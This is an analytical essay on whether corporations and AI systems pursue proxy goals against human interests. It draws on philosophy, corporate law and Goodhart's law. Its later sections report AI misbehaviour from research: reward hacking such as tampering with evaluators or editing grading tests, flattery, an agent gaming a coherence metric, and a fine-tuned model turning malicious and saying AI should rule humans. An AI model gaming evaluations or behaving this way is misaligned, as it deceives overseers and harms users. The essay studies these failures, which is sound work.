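# Do Corporations and AI Systems Pursue Goals Against Human Interests, and Is Public Distrust of Them Warranted?

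## The comparison between corporations and AI, and the argument built on it

Writers have compared corporations with thinking machines since at least 1950. They argue that people built both to serve them, and that both try to increase a number (profit in one case, a training score in the other) that can rise without giving people what they wanted. Some writers use the comparison to explain why artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous, and others use it to explain what is wrong with corporations. It also suggests why the public might distrust both and why that distrust might be warranted.

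### Corporations, AI systems and alignment

A corporation is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and it acts through its directors and employees. It continues to exist even if all its shareholders sell their shares or die. In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross read out a similar definition by the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd and asked the audience whether it sounded like a piece of software. Stross noted that before 1844, founding a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act of that year let anyone register one for a fee. Later laws limited shareholders' liability, so that investors in a failed company can lose only what they invested.

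An AI system is a trained model together with the software, instructions and tools through which it acts. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, often billions of them. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. The developer, meaning the company that trains the system, picks a formula that scores the model's output, and a training program then nudges the parameters over and over in whatever direction improves the score. In its simplest form each nudge is

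$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L(\theta)$ for the loss (a number that is high when the output scores badly), $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A language model first trains to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Later stages reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Human welfare enters this procedure only so far as the score reflects it.

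*Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), gives an example of how a score can mislead. Social media companies use programs to choose what each user sees, and typically design them to maximise the probability of a click. Russell argues that changing users to make them more predictable achieves this better than simply showing them things they like, because it is easier to choose things that predictable people will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He also blames these programs for the resurgence of fascism, but this mechanism does not support so large a claim. Still, a program could change users in this way without malice or much intelligence.

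Here "goal" means an outcome that an entity's behaviour reliably steers towards across varied circumstances, whether or not the entity has a mind. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what they actually want. An AI system is aligned with a group of people when its goal matches their interests. An entity is misaligned when the goal it pursues diverges from the interests it is supposed to serve. Both judgements depend on whose interests are considered. A feed that maximises clicks may suit the company that runs it but waste the user's evening. A factory that dumps waste in a river may serve its owners and customers but injure people downstream who are neither, and their interests are human interests too.

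### From Wiener to "slow AI"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against handing decisions over to machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised). He cited the tale of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener thought a decision-making machine that cannot learn is literal-minded in the same way. He compared one that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make decisions its owners would have made or would accept. He extended the warning to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods", arguing that it matters little that these parts are flesh and blood.

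Wiener's remark covers a list of institutions that includes corporations, armies and government offices, and profit plays no part in it. He complains that they all give wrong answers when people ask them the wrong questions. Later writers narrowed the idea to companies and money, which made it more specific but also easier to attack, since a ministry can pursue a bad target as hard as any firm.

Tim Maly gave the narrower version in 2013, in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He had been reading about an imagined AI whose makers reward it by pressing a button. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and press the button itself. Maly responded that such a thing already exists in the form of profit-maximising firms. He conceded that these firms have added a lot of value to the world, but said that in many important cases they also harm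 people. He suggested that pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving human life, though never identical to it, until companies became able to reshape the world instead of pleasing customers and the two goals diverged. Maly offered little evidence for this change beyond the influence of money on American politics, and he warned that colonialism and racism make it hard to defend the idea that the pursuit of profit served people well in earlier centuries.

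The idea spread in late 2017, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had put AI catastrophe in the news. A standard example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI, whose sole goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole earth into a paperclip factory. Jeremy Lent replied in an essay for Common Dreams that people had already created such a thing in the corporation. He based his case on the law. Limited liability creates what economists call moral hazard, because investors keep all of the gain from a reckless venture but bear only part of the loss. Lent added that corporations cannot go to prison, that no single country's laws constrain the largest of them, and that in theory they can exist forever. (Stross, however, put the lifespan of a typical company on the S&P 500 share index at under 20 years, down from 60 in the 1950s.) Lent wanted governments to grant charters only to companies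 that pursue social and environmental results alongside financial ones, and he wanted companies that break their own standards to face lawsuits.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang starts from Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine cleverer than any human could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, an ability he calls insight. He then realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, and they learn to let the market decide what "good" means.

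Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs, and his version of the comparison gives the fullest account of where the goal comes from. Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and all of them share an implicit one, which is to bring in revenue. A company that fails to do so goes bust or is bought by a bigger one. Car companies usually make money by making cars, but sometimes they do it by changing their surroundings so that money comes in regardless. Stross described them spending on lobbyists, and on bribes where they could get away with it, to obtain laws that favour driving. He counted about one and a quarter million road deaths a year among the results. His comparison of revenue to breathing shows a gap in the argument, because mammals must breathe to live but do not try to breathe as much as possible. Similarly, the threat of going bust pushes companies to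 earn enough to survive, which is a weaker pressure than one to earn all they can.

Russell brought the comparison into academic computer science. He thinks it is a mistake to give an AI a fixed objective, because nobody can write down everything people care about, and he sees the same mistake in shareholder capitalism. In a Financial Times interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said to "think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system". He said its fixed objective is profit, its components are human, and "it has won". In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and applies the term to both corporations and software.

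These writers agree less than they seem to about what is maximised and what maximises it, so an argument that holds for one version of the comparison may not hold for another. Maly and Russell say companies maximise profit, Lent says returns to investors, Chiang says market share, and Stross mostly says revenue. These quantities often diverge. A start-up, for example, can lose money for years while its revenue and market share grow. Lent treats the single corporation as the maximiser, while Russell's example is an entire industry, which has no board and whose members compete with each other. Stross admitted that the car industry only looks like a paperclip maximiser if one adds oil, road building and insurance. Maly in places meant capitalism as a whole.

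### Opposite morals

Lent thought the warnings about AI were justified and wanted the same alarm about corporations. Chiang, by contrast, wrote that fear of superintelligent AI shows technologists' inability to imagine moderation, not a real threat, and that they have made "a devil in their own image". He worried instead about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) presented this as a prophecy about predatory capitalism, although Chiang asked only that companies rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. In a later interview, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said more generally that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

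In Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist called Chiang's essay an incoherent mess. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted the comparison between corporations and AI in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He argued that the people who make up Facebook know that people value time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent AI might be in the same position. However, he thought the comparison was no reason to dismiss AI risk, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no reason to conclude that there will never be fusion power.

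Alexander is right about that step. If corporations show that a capable system can register what people value and ignore it, the AI worry becomes a little more plausible, if anything. But his post doesn't answer Chiang's other argument, that "superintelligence" is too vague a notion to support any forecast and could as easily mean a benevolent genie. Alexander told one reader that he would answer an argument about AI itself once Chiang made one, and the reader replied with the passage that makes this argument.

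Other people find the comparison reassuring. They reason that corporations have pursued profit for centuries while people have grown far richer and courts, regulators and competitors have kept the damage within bounds. On this view, AI needs the kind of management that companies get and no special alarm. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) proposes similar management for AI, with compulsory registration of powerful models, regular disclosure, and audits against common standards like those that accountants use. But he argues that boards and executives often fail to restrain their companies, because being paid in stock options gives them the same goal as the company they are supposed to govern. His example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied to limit the risk warnings for its opioid OxyContin and faced consequences only after most of the damage was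 done. People who hold the reassuring view also assume that whatever restrains companies would restrain AI. Critics of the comparison deny this, partly because software can act much faster than any organisation of people.

People still make the comparison. The education scholar Punya Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, credits Stross with changing how he thinks. The comparison is also easier to test now. Chiang and Stross were comparing corporations with a machine that nobody had built, but there is now a record of how both corporations and AI systems behave.

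### The argument in five steps

Distrust is the expectation that another party will fail or harm one's interests. It is stronger than a mere lack of trust, which is what most people have towards a stranger. Distrust is warranted when it fits the evidence about how the other party behaves. With those definitions, the argument from the comparison to the public's attitude goes like this:

1. Corporations and some AI systems pursue goals.
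2. Those goals are proxies for human welfare.
3. Hard pursuit of a proxy harms people where the proxy and their welfare part.
4. Existing checks do not fully prevent this harm.
5. Public distrust responds to this divergence.

The conclusion is that the distrust is warranted.

The essays above supply material of very uneven quality for steps 1 to 4. Step 5 describes the people who distrust corporations and AI, so evidence about corporate or machine behaviour cannot establish it. Suppose a chemical company poisons a river to save money and the inspectors miss it. Steps 1 to 4 all hold, but the nearby town may distrust the company only because of layoffs ten years ago. The town's suspicion is then accurate by luck, and it would remain if the company cleaned up the river.

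Chiang's remark about capitalism suggests one way step 5 could fail for AI. If people distrust AI because they distrust the companies that sell it, their distrust is not evidence about the AI systems' goals, and they would be just as suspicious of a perfectly aligned system from an unpopular company. O'Reilly would reply that the companies and their AI systems cannot be separated so cleanly, since corporations own the systems and pass their objectives on to them.

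Distrust can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to proxies. A bank that loses its customers' records through carelessness deserves their distrust, even though carelessness is not the pursuit of a goal. The same is true of an AI system that gives bad medical advice because it lacks the knowledge. Chiang complained that running a business online without Google is almost impossible, and people can reasonably be wary of depending that much on any company, whatever it is trying to maximise.

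The word "fully" in step 4 is also a problem, because checks fail to fully prevent harm whether they stop ninety-nine harms in a hundred or only one. Someone who expects an occasional scandal and someone who expects every company to cheat whenever it can are both distrustful, but the same four steps cannot justify both levels of distrust.

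## Whether a corporation or an AI system has goals of its own

Step 1 is the claim that corporations and some AI systems pursue goals. People talk this way about almost anything, even saying that water "wants" to run downhill, so the claim is only interesting if it could turn out false. Philosophers have proposed two tests. A thing passes the easy one if treating it as though it had aims helps to predict what it will do. It passes the harder one if something inside it functions as beliefs and desires.

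### The intentional stance

The easy test of whether something has goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting behaviour. People take the physical stance when they predict from materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does in knowing what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. They take the design stance when they assume a thing works as its makers intended, so they can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They take the intentional stance when they treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this last method predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires.

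Dennett accepts that this method works on many things, including chess computers, clams and, in a modest way, thermostats. He also raises a possible counterexample, the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. He excludes it because the description adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and they chose its "desire" to match.

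He also thinks that when we attribute goals, we describe a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. Unless they also see that the broker is ordering 500 shares of General Motors, they miss the pattern, which is that a thousand other sets of finger movements would have had the same effect on the market.

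Companies pass this test easily. If the price of diesel doubles, an outsider can predict that a haulage firm will raise its charges and drop its least profitable routes, without knowing anything about the people who work there. Many AI systems pass it too. If a user asks a coding assistant to fix a failing program, the assistant will probably read the error message, change the code, run it again and try something else if that fails. These predictions are loose, as are the ones people make about each other. Dennett points out that using the intentional stance to predict a chess player's next move usually leaves several plausible moves, and that the stance is useful because it rules out the rest.

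But a thermostat passes too, and no one worries about thermostats. Dennett responds by imagining an improved one. Engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job, such as regulating the water in a tank, and makes its goal more definitely about keeping this room warm. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this lesson to AI, recommending that people ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it "is an agent". This is sensible, though it makes step 1 a matter of degree.

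### Group agency and the discursive dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of an agent. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. List considers the success of Dennett's method good evidence that something meets these conditions, but not what makes it an agent. He thinks companies, courts and states can meet the conditions, but the pedestrians on a street do not, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

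His main argument is that social scientists cannot explain what organised groups do without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model a firm as a single decision-maker. If the best explanation of something's behaviour requires it to have a property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property.

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses a voting puzzle, which he calls the discursive dilemma, to argue that "the company believes" is more than shorthand for what its directors believe. His main example has three judges, but the puzzle works just as well with three directors deciding whether to build a factory. They all agree that the company should build it if, and only if, the factory will pay for itself and the company can safely borrow the money.

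| | Will it pay for itself? | Is borrowing safe? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the chair asks only whether to build, the board votes against it two to one. If the chair instead holds a vote on each of the two conditions for building, both pass, so the board decides to build even though two of its three members think it should not.

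The puzzle arises whenever each condition has a majority behind it but no majority accepts both. If $P$ and $Q$ are the sets of directors who accept each condition, and $n$ is the size of the board, that means

$$|P| > \tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad |Q| > \tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad |P \cap Q| \le \tfrac{n}{2}.$$

The overlap $|P \cap Q|$ is at least $|P| + |Q| - n$, so the puzzle cannot arise over two conditions if more than three-quarters of the board accept each of them. With three or more conditions, a majority can accept each one even though no one accepts them all. Pettit describes three employees who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the measure would work, and a majority thinks the loss is bearable, but all three reject the sacrifice.

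A board can't avoid this problem by voting only on final decisions, because it meets more than once. Suppose the directors resolve in January that a factory would be profitable and in March that borrowing is safe. If a majority then votes in June against building the factory, that vote contradicts the earlier resolutions. To stay consistent, the board must either build against the wishes of most members or retract something that most of them still believe. Pettit thinks that groups that require themselves to be consistent in this way have minds of their own.

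One objection to treating the board as a single agent is that directors can see where a vote is heading, and some will vote strategically. Director A, who opposes the factory, could pretend to think that it won't pay. The board would then reject the condition that it will, by two votes to one, and the plan would fail. Explaining this outcome requires knowing A's strategy, which treating the board as a single agent would hide. The board would still hold a view that most members reject, though, because A and C both privately think the factory would pay. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma is a lesson about designing institutions and doesn't show that groups have minds. The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization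 of Individuals* (2026), which sets List and Pettit's theory against experimental research on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions.

Step 1 does not require that groups have minds. It requires only that polling the directors on a question may not reveal what the company will do about it. However, the dilemma concerns single decisions, so it does not show that a company has any lasting goal, let alone that the goal is profit.

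List extends the account to AI by reversing the usual comparison, suggesting that corporations are a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He thinks the case for AI is simpler in one respect. A company is made up of people, which always raises the worry that its actions are really just theirs. People design and launch an AI system, but they are not parts of it, and it may need little from them once it is running. List compares the designers to parents, who help shape their children but do not perform their grown children's actions. He limits this argument to fairly autonomous systems and allows that weaker ones may be better viewed as advanced tools.

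### Whether US law makes profit the goal

If a corporation does have a lasting goal, people usually take it to be profit. Brette, in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, calls large companies "profit robots" that people have designed to maximise profit by any available means. The legal record does not clearly support the common claim that US law requires this by obliging directors to maximise returns to shareholders.

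People who make the claim usually cite a case about Henry Ford. He had been cutting the price of his cars, from $900 to $440 according to Casebriefs' *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, and the Dodge brothers, who were shareholders, sued for a larger dividend. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) states that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", a remark Rhee (2023) calls gratuitous. The judges made Ford pay a dividend but refused to stop him from expanding his factories, which they regarded as a business matter for the directors.

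In the best-known case about a duty to seek profit, Ford may already have been seeking it, though he appeared to be a philanthropist. According to Roe's *Dodge v. Ford* (2021), he needed cash to build an enormous new plant, and he had raised wages to keep unions out and his workers motivated. Roe says Ford was protecting a very profitable monopoly, and that admitting this in court would have damaged the Ford brand.

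The court's refusal to second-guess Ford's expansion plans reflects the business judgment rule, under which courts generally leave decisions to directors who act in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about the many US companies incorporated in that state, says the rule covers charitable gifts, higher wages and the promotion of a corporate culture, so long as directors could rationally think these will eventually benefit shareholders. Directors can nearly always claim such a benefit, so their duty to shareholders is hard to enforce if they are willing to make that claim.

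In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a court cancelled a plan adopted by craigslist's directors, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who owned most of the classified advertising site. eBay owned a significant minority stake, and the plan effectively prevented it from selling its shares as a single block. The directors said the plan would protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths, and they openly rejected maximising shareholders' wealth as an aim. The court held that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders.

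The ruling was narrower than the strong claim it seems to support. The court was applying a stricter standard than the business judgment rule, because the plan was a defence against a change of control. It also found that the men's real motive was to punish eBay for competing with them. It said that nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders, and that they were free to keep running the site their own way while they controlled it. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains that they also won part of the case under the business judgment rule, and kept a change to the board's structure that stopped eBay from electing a director by itself.

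Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) decided *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, in which family-owned companies objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives. One argument against them was that for-profit companies exist simply to make money. The majority replied that making money is a central aim of such companies, but the law does not require them to pursue it "at the expense of everything else". It noted that more than half the states recognised benefit corporations, which have a public purpose alongside profit. According to *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court had never before addressed what corporations are for, and the companies' religious claim depended on its answer.

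*Hobby Lobby* did not overrule *eBay*. State law governs what a corporation may pursue, as the Supreme Court acknowledged, and the companies before it came from Pennsylvania and Oklahoma. The two decisions are also more consistent than they first appear. The Supreme Court said that a company may spend money on reducing pollution beyond what the law requires "so long as its owners agree". The families in *Hobby Lobby* agreed, but a major shareholder in craigslist did not. Rasmusen explains in a comment on *Hobby Lobby* that putting shareholders first means pursuing whatever they want, which is usually money but need not be.

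Even then, the law defines shareholders' interests narrowly. In 2024 an investor in Meta argued that directors should consider the harm a company does to its shareholders' other investments. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. A board can therefore fulfill its duties while making its own shareholders poorer overall.

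The law therefore favours profit but does not require anyone to maximise it. Whether a particular company has profit as its goal depends on how it behaves, and companies vary. Hobby Lobby closes its shops on Sundays even though its owners estimate that this costs millions in sales. A large listed company is under more pressure to seek profit, because its executives are often paid in shares and its investors can replace the board. We can reasonably say that most such companies seek profit, in the sense that assuming they do predicts their behaviour well in many situations. The statutes and cases do not justify the stronger claim that they maximise it.

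### Three things that "the goal of an AI system" can mean

People also use the word "goal" for three different things when they talk about an AI system. The first is the developer's stated aim, such as building a helpful and honest assistant. The second is the training target, the score that the training program pushes up. The third is the tendencies the system actually learned. Only the learned tendencies are a goal in the sense that step 1 requires, because they steer the system's behaviour after training.

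*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows that a program can learn to pursue something other than what its designers intended, even when the reward matches their aim. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so training did not favour either one.

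It is harder to tell whether a language model has goals than whether a video game character does, because nobody can list all the situations the model might face. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single ranking could account for their answers. A single ranking fit the answers of larger models better, which suggests that something like stable preferences appears as models grow. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model that states a consistent preference may not act on it.

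Training an AI model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The training covered only writing such code, yet the model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should rule over humans. This did not happen when the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Training rewarded the same output in both cases, so knowing what a developer rewards is not enough to know what the system has learned.

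### Many people in a company, many characters in a model

The most common objection to the idea that corporations have goals of their own is that a corporation is a coalition. Its employees want wages, its managers want promotion and its shareholders want dividends, and what looks like the corporation's goal is just the current state of a bargain among them. The Supreme Court came close to this view in *Hobby Lobby*, when it said that a corporation is a form of organisation people use to get what they want, and that it cannot do anything without those people.

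List accepts that a group's members may disagree deeply, even about its objectives. He replies that this does not matter as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. For example, the haulage firm raises its prices whether or not its drivers care about profit, and would probably do the same after replacing half its staff. This is a good reply, but it only works for companies that behave in a unified way. If one division of a company lobbies for a carbon tax while another lobbies against it, it may be more accurate to say that the company has no goal on the matter. The reply also fails for the "fossil fuel industry" in Russell's version of the comparison, unless its competing firms act together.

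A similar objection applies to language models. They learn from text by an enormous number of people, and can continue it in the voice of an honest person or a swindler. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a model may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On this view, a model can play many characters but contains no single thing that wants anything.

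Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic gave a partial answer in 2026, which they call the persona selection model. They agree that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, but they think later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet. If so, an assistant can have fairly stable aims even though the underlying network could simulate other characters. This would also help explain the result with the flawed code, since training a model to secretly sabotage its users may teach it to play someone malicious. They leave open whether the network has any aims beyond the character's.

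How well this defends step 1 depends on what counts as the system. The network alone is a poor candidate for having a goal, because a different opening instruction can bring out a different character. An AI system, as the term is used here, also includes the instructions and tools around the network, which keep the character much steadier. But the company that runs the system can rewrite those instructions overnight and may change the system's goals by doing so, whereas a board of directors' goals are harder to change that way.

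## How pursuing a measurable substitute can harm people

According to steps 2 and 3, corporations and AI systems can harm people by pursuing proxies for human welfare. Economists and computer scientists have both worked out how this can happen. They agree that pursuing a proxy that leaves something out usually does harm, but their results range from almost no harm to catastrophe, mostly because of differences in a few assumptions.

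### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant separate four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

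The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart. When a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors. A bank that promotes the traders with the largest profits promotes some of them because they were lucky. If luck and skill vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, a trader who beat the average by ten million pounds owes, on average, only five million of that to skill. An AI developer that generates a hundred answers and keeps the one a scoring program rates highest likewise selects partly for the program's mistakes.

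Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores. Discounting stops the bank from expecting too much, but if luck affects every trader equally, the same trader still ranks first. Without discounting, the bank will be disappointed, but either way it does better than it would by choosing at random.

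That reassurance depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the measure as the sum of the goal and an error, and finds that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the regime in which further optimisation does harm. An investor who ranks companies by reported profit growth could face a similar problem. Companies that report good growth are usually good businesses, but the few that report miraculous growth may mostly be frauds.

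Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has seen it work. A supermarket chain might notice that its shops with slightly fewer staff make more money, and keep cutting until too few people are left to fill the shelves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that researchers had an AI agent improve a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups, and scored the results on how coherent the groups were. The agent raised the score by making more and smaller groups, until the deepest levels held groups of one. A group of one is perfectly coherent, but the resulting hierarchy was unusable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but the model later reaches unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial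 features.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does not raise the goal. A software company may find that customers who log in every day rarely cancel, and start sending daily reminders. Logins rise, but a customer who logs in only to clear a reminder is as likely to cancel as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long. If a scoring program favours length, a system trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no better.

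Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites the more ordinary example of a car repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which leads them to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need. The AI equivalent is a system that manipulates its own evaluation, for instance by altering the tests that grade its code. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) were not expected to capture this variant, because the models were too weak to do it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists tampering with the evaluator, along with flattery and wordiness, as a form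 of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a target in a way that defeats its purpose.

These failures hurt different people. The bank itself loses by promoting lucky traders, and the software company wastes its own money on reminders, so both have a reason to notice and stop. At the repair shop, customers pay for the needless work, and the owner may profit from it.

### How a reward moves effort

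A proxy can also do harm when the measurement is perfectly accurate, by drawing effort away from everything else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills the tests covered.

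A small example shows how the opponents could be right. Someone has ten units of effort to divide between a task $x$, whose results others can measure, and a task $y$, whose results they cannot. Human welfare depends on both:

$$W = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 10$$

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task does less good than the one before. Suppose the person maximises $\sqrt{x} + w\sqrt{y}$, where $w$ is the weight they give to the unmeasured task. Their best choice is to set $y = w^2 x$, with these results:

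| Weight on the unmeasured task ($w$) | $x$ | $y$ | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

In a firm, $x$ could be sales and $y$ safety. A manager who cares only about a sales bonus spends nothing on safety, and welfare falls to 3.16. Another manager might give safety half the weight it deserves, perhaps out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. Safety then gets two units instead of five, but welfare is 4.24, only about 5 per cent below the maximum.

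For an AI system, $x$ could be effort spent on scoring well on a test and $y$ effort spent on what the user needs. An assistant asked for medical information can use its limited computation to sound confident and friendly, which raters notice, or to check the facts, which raters often can't judge. If its training rewards only the impression it makes, that training gives it no reason to check the facts. If it has also learned to give accuracy half the weight it should, it checks them, but too little.

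Both readings depend on the assumption that total effort stays at ten units. But companies pay bonuses partly to make people work harder, and extra effort could make up for a bad split. In this example, total effort would have to double, because twenty units spent entirely on $x$ give a welfare of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47, the same as ten units split evenly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI systems in general. They use a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for how far an AI system's behaviour follows its evaluation instead of what its designers want. If the evaluation gives the tasks it covers their proper weight, an unmeasured task gets only $1 - \lambda$ of the weight it deserves, so the table's row for 0.5 is the case $\lambda = 0.5$. They prove that whenever an evaluation leaves out some aspect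 of quality, the result is worse than the best possible, and they conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

An inevitable distortion can still be too small to matter. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the system underweights the unmeasured task by a tenth, but the resulting loss is about a seventh of one per cent, too small to show in the table's two decimal places.

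Wang and Huang's argument about tools is more worrying. A system with several tools can misuse each one and can also combine any two of them badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so unless a developer's spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs, the share of possible misuses it checks shrinks towards zero. But some misuses are more dangerous than others, and a developer that checks the fifty most dangerous combinations may have covered most of the risk.

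Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how large the reward for measured work should be. If the measurement is exact and the worker would do some of both tasks anyway, the best reward per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha = B_x - B_y \frac{C_{xy}}{C_{yy}}$$

Here $B_x$ and $B_y$ are the benefits of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{yy}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{xy}$ is how much work on the measured task adds to that burden. In other words, the reward should equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If drilling grammar instead makes it easier for a teacher to teach essay writing, $C_{xy}$ is negative, and the school should reward grammar scores more than grammar alone would justify.

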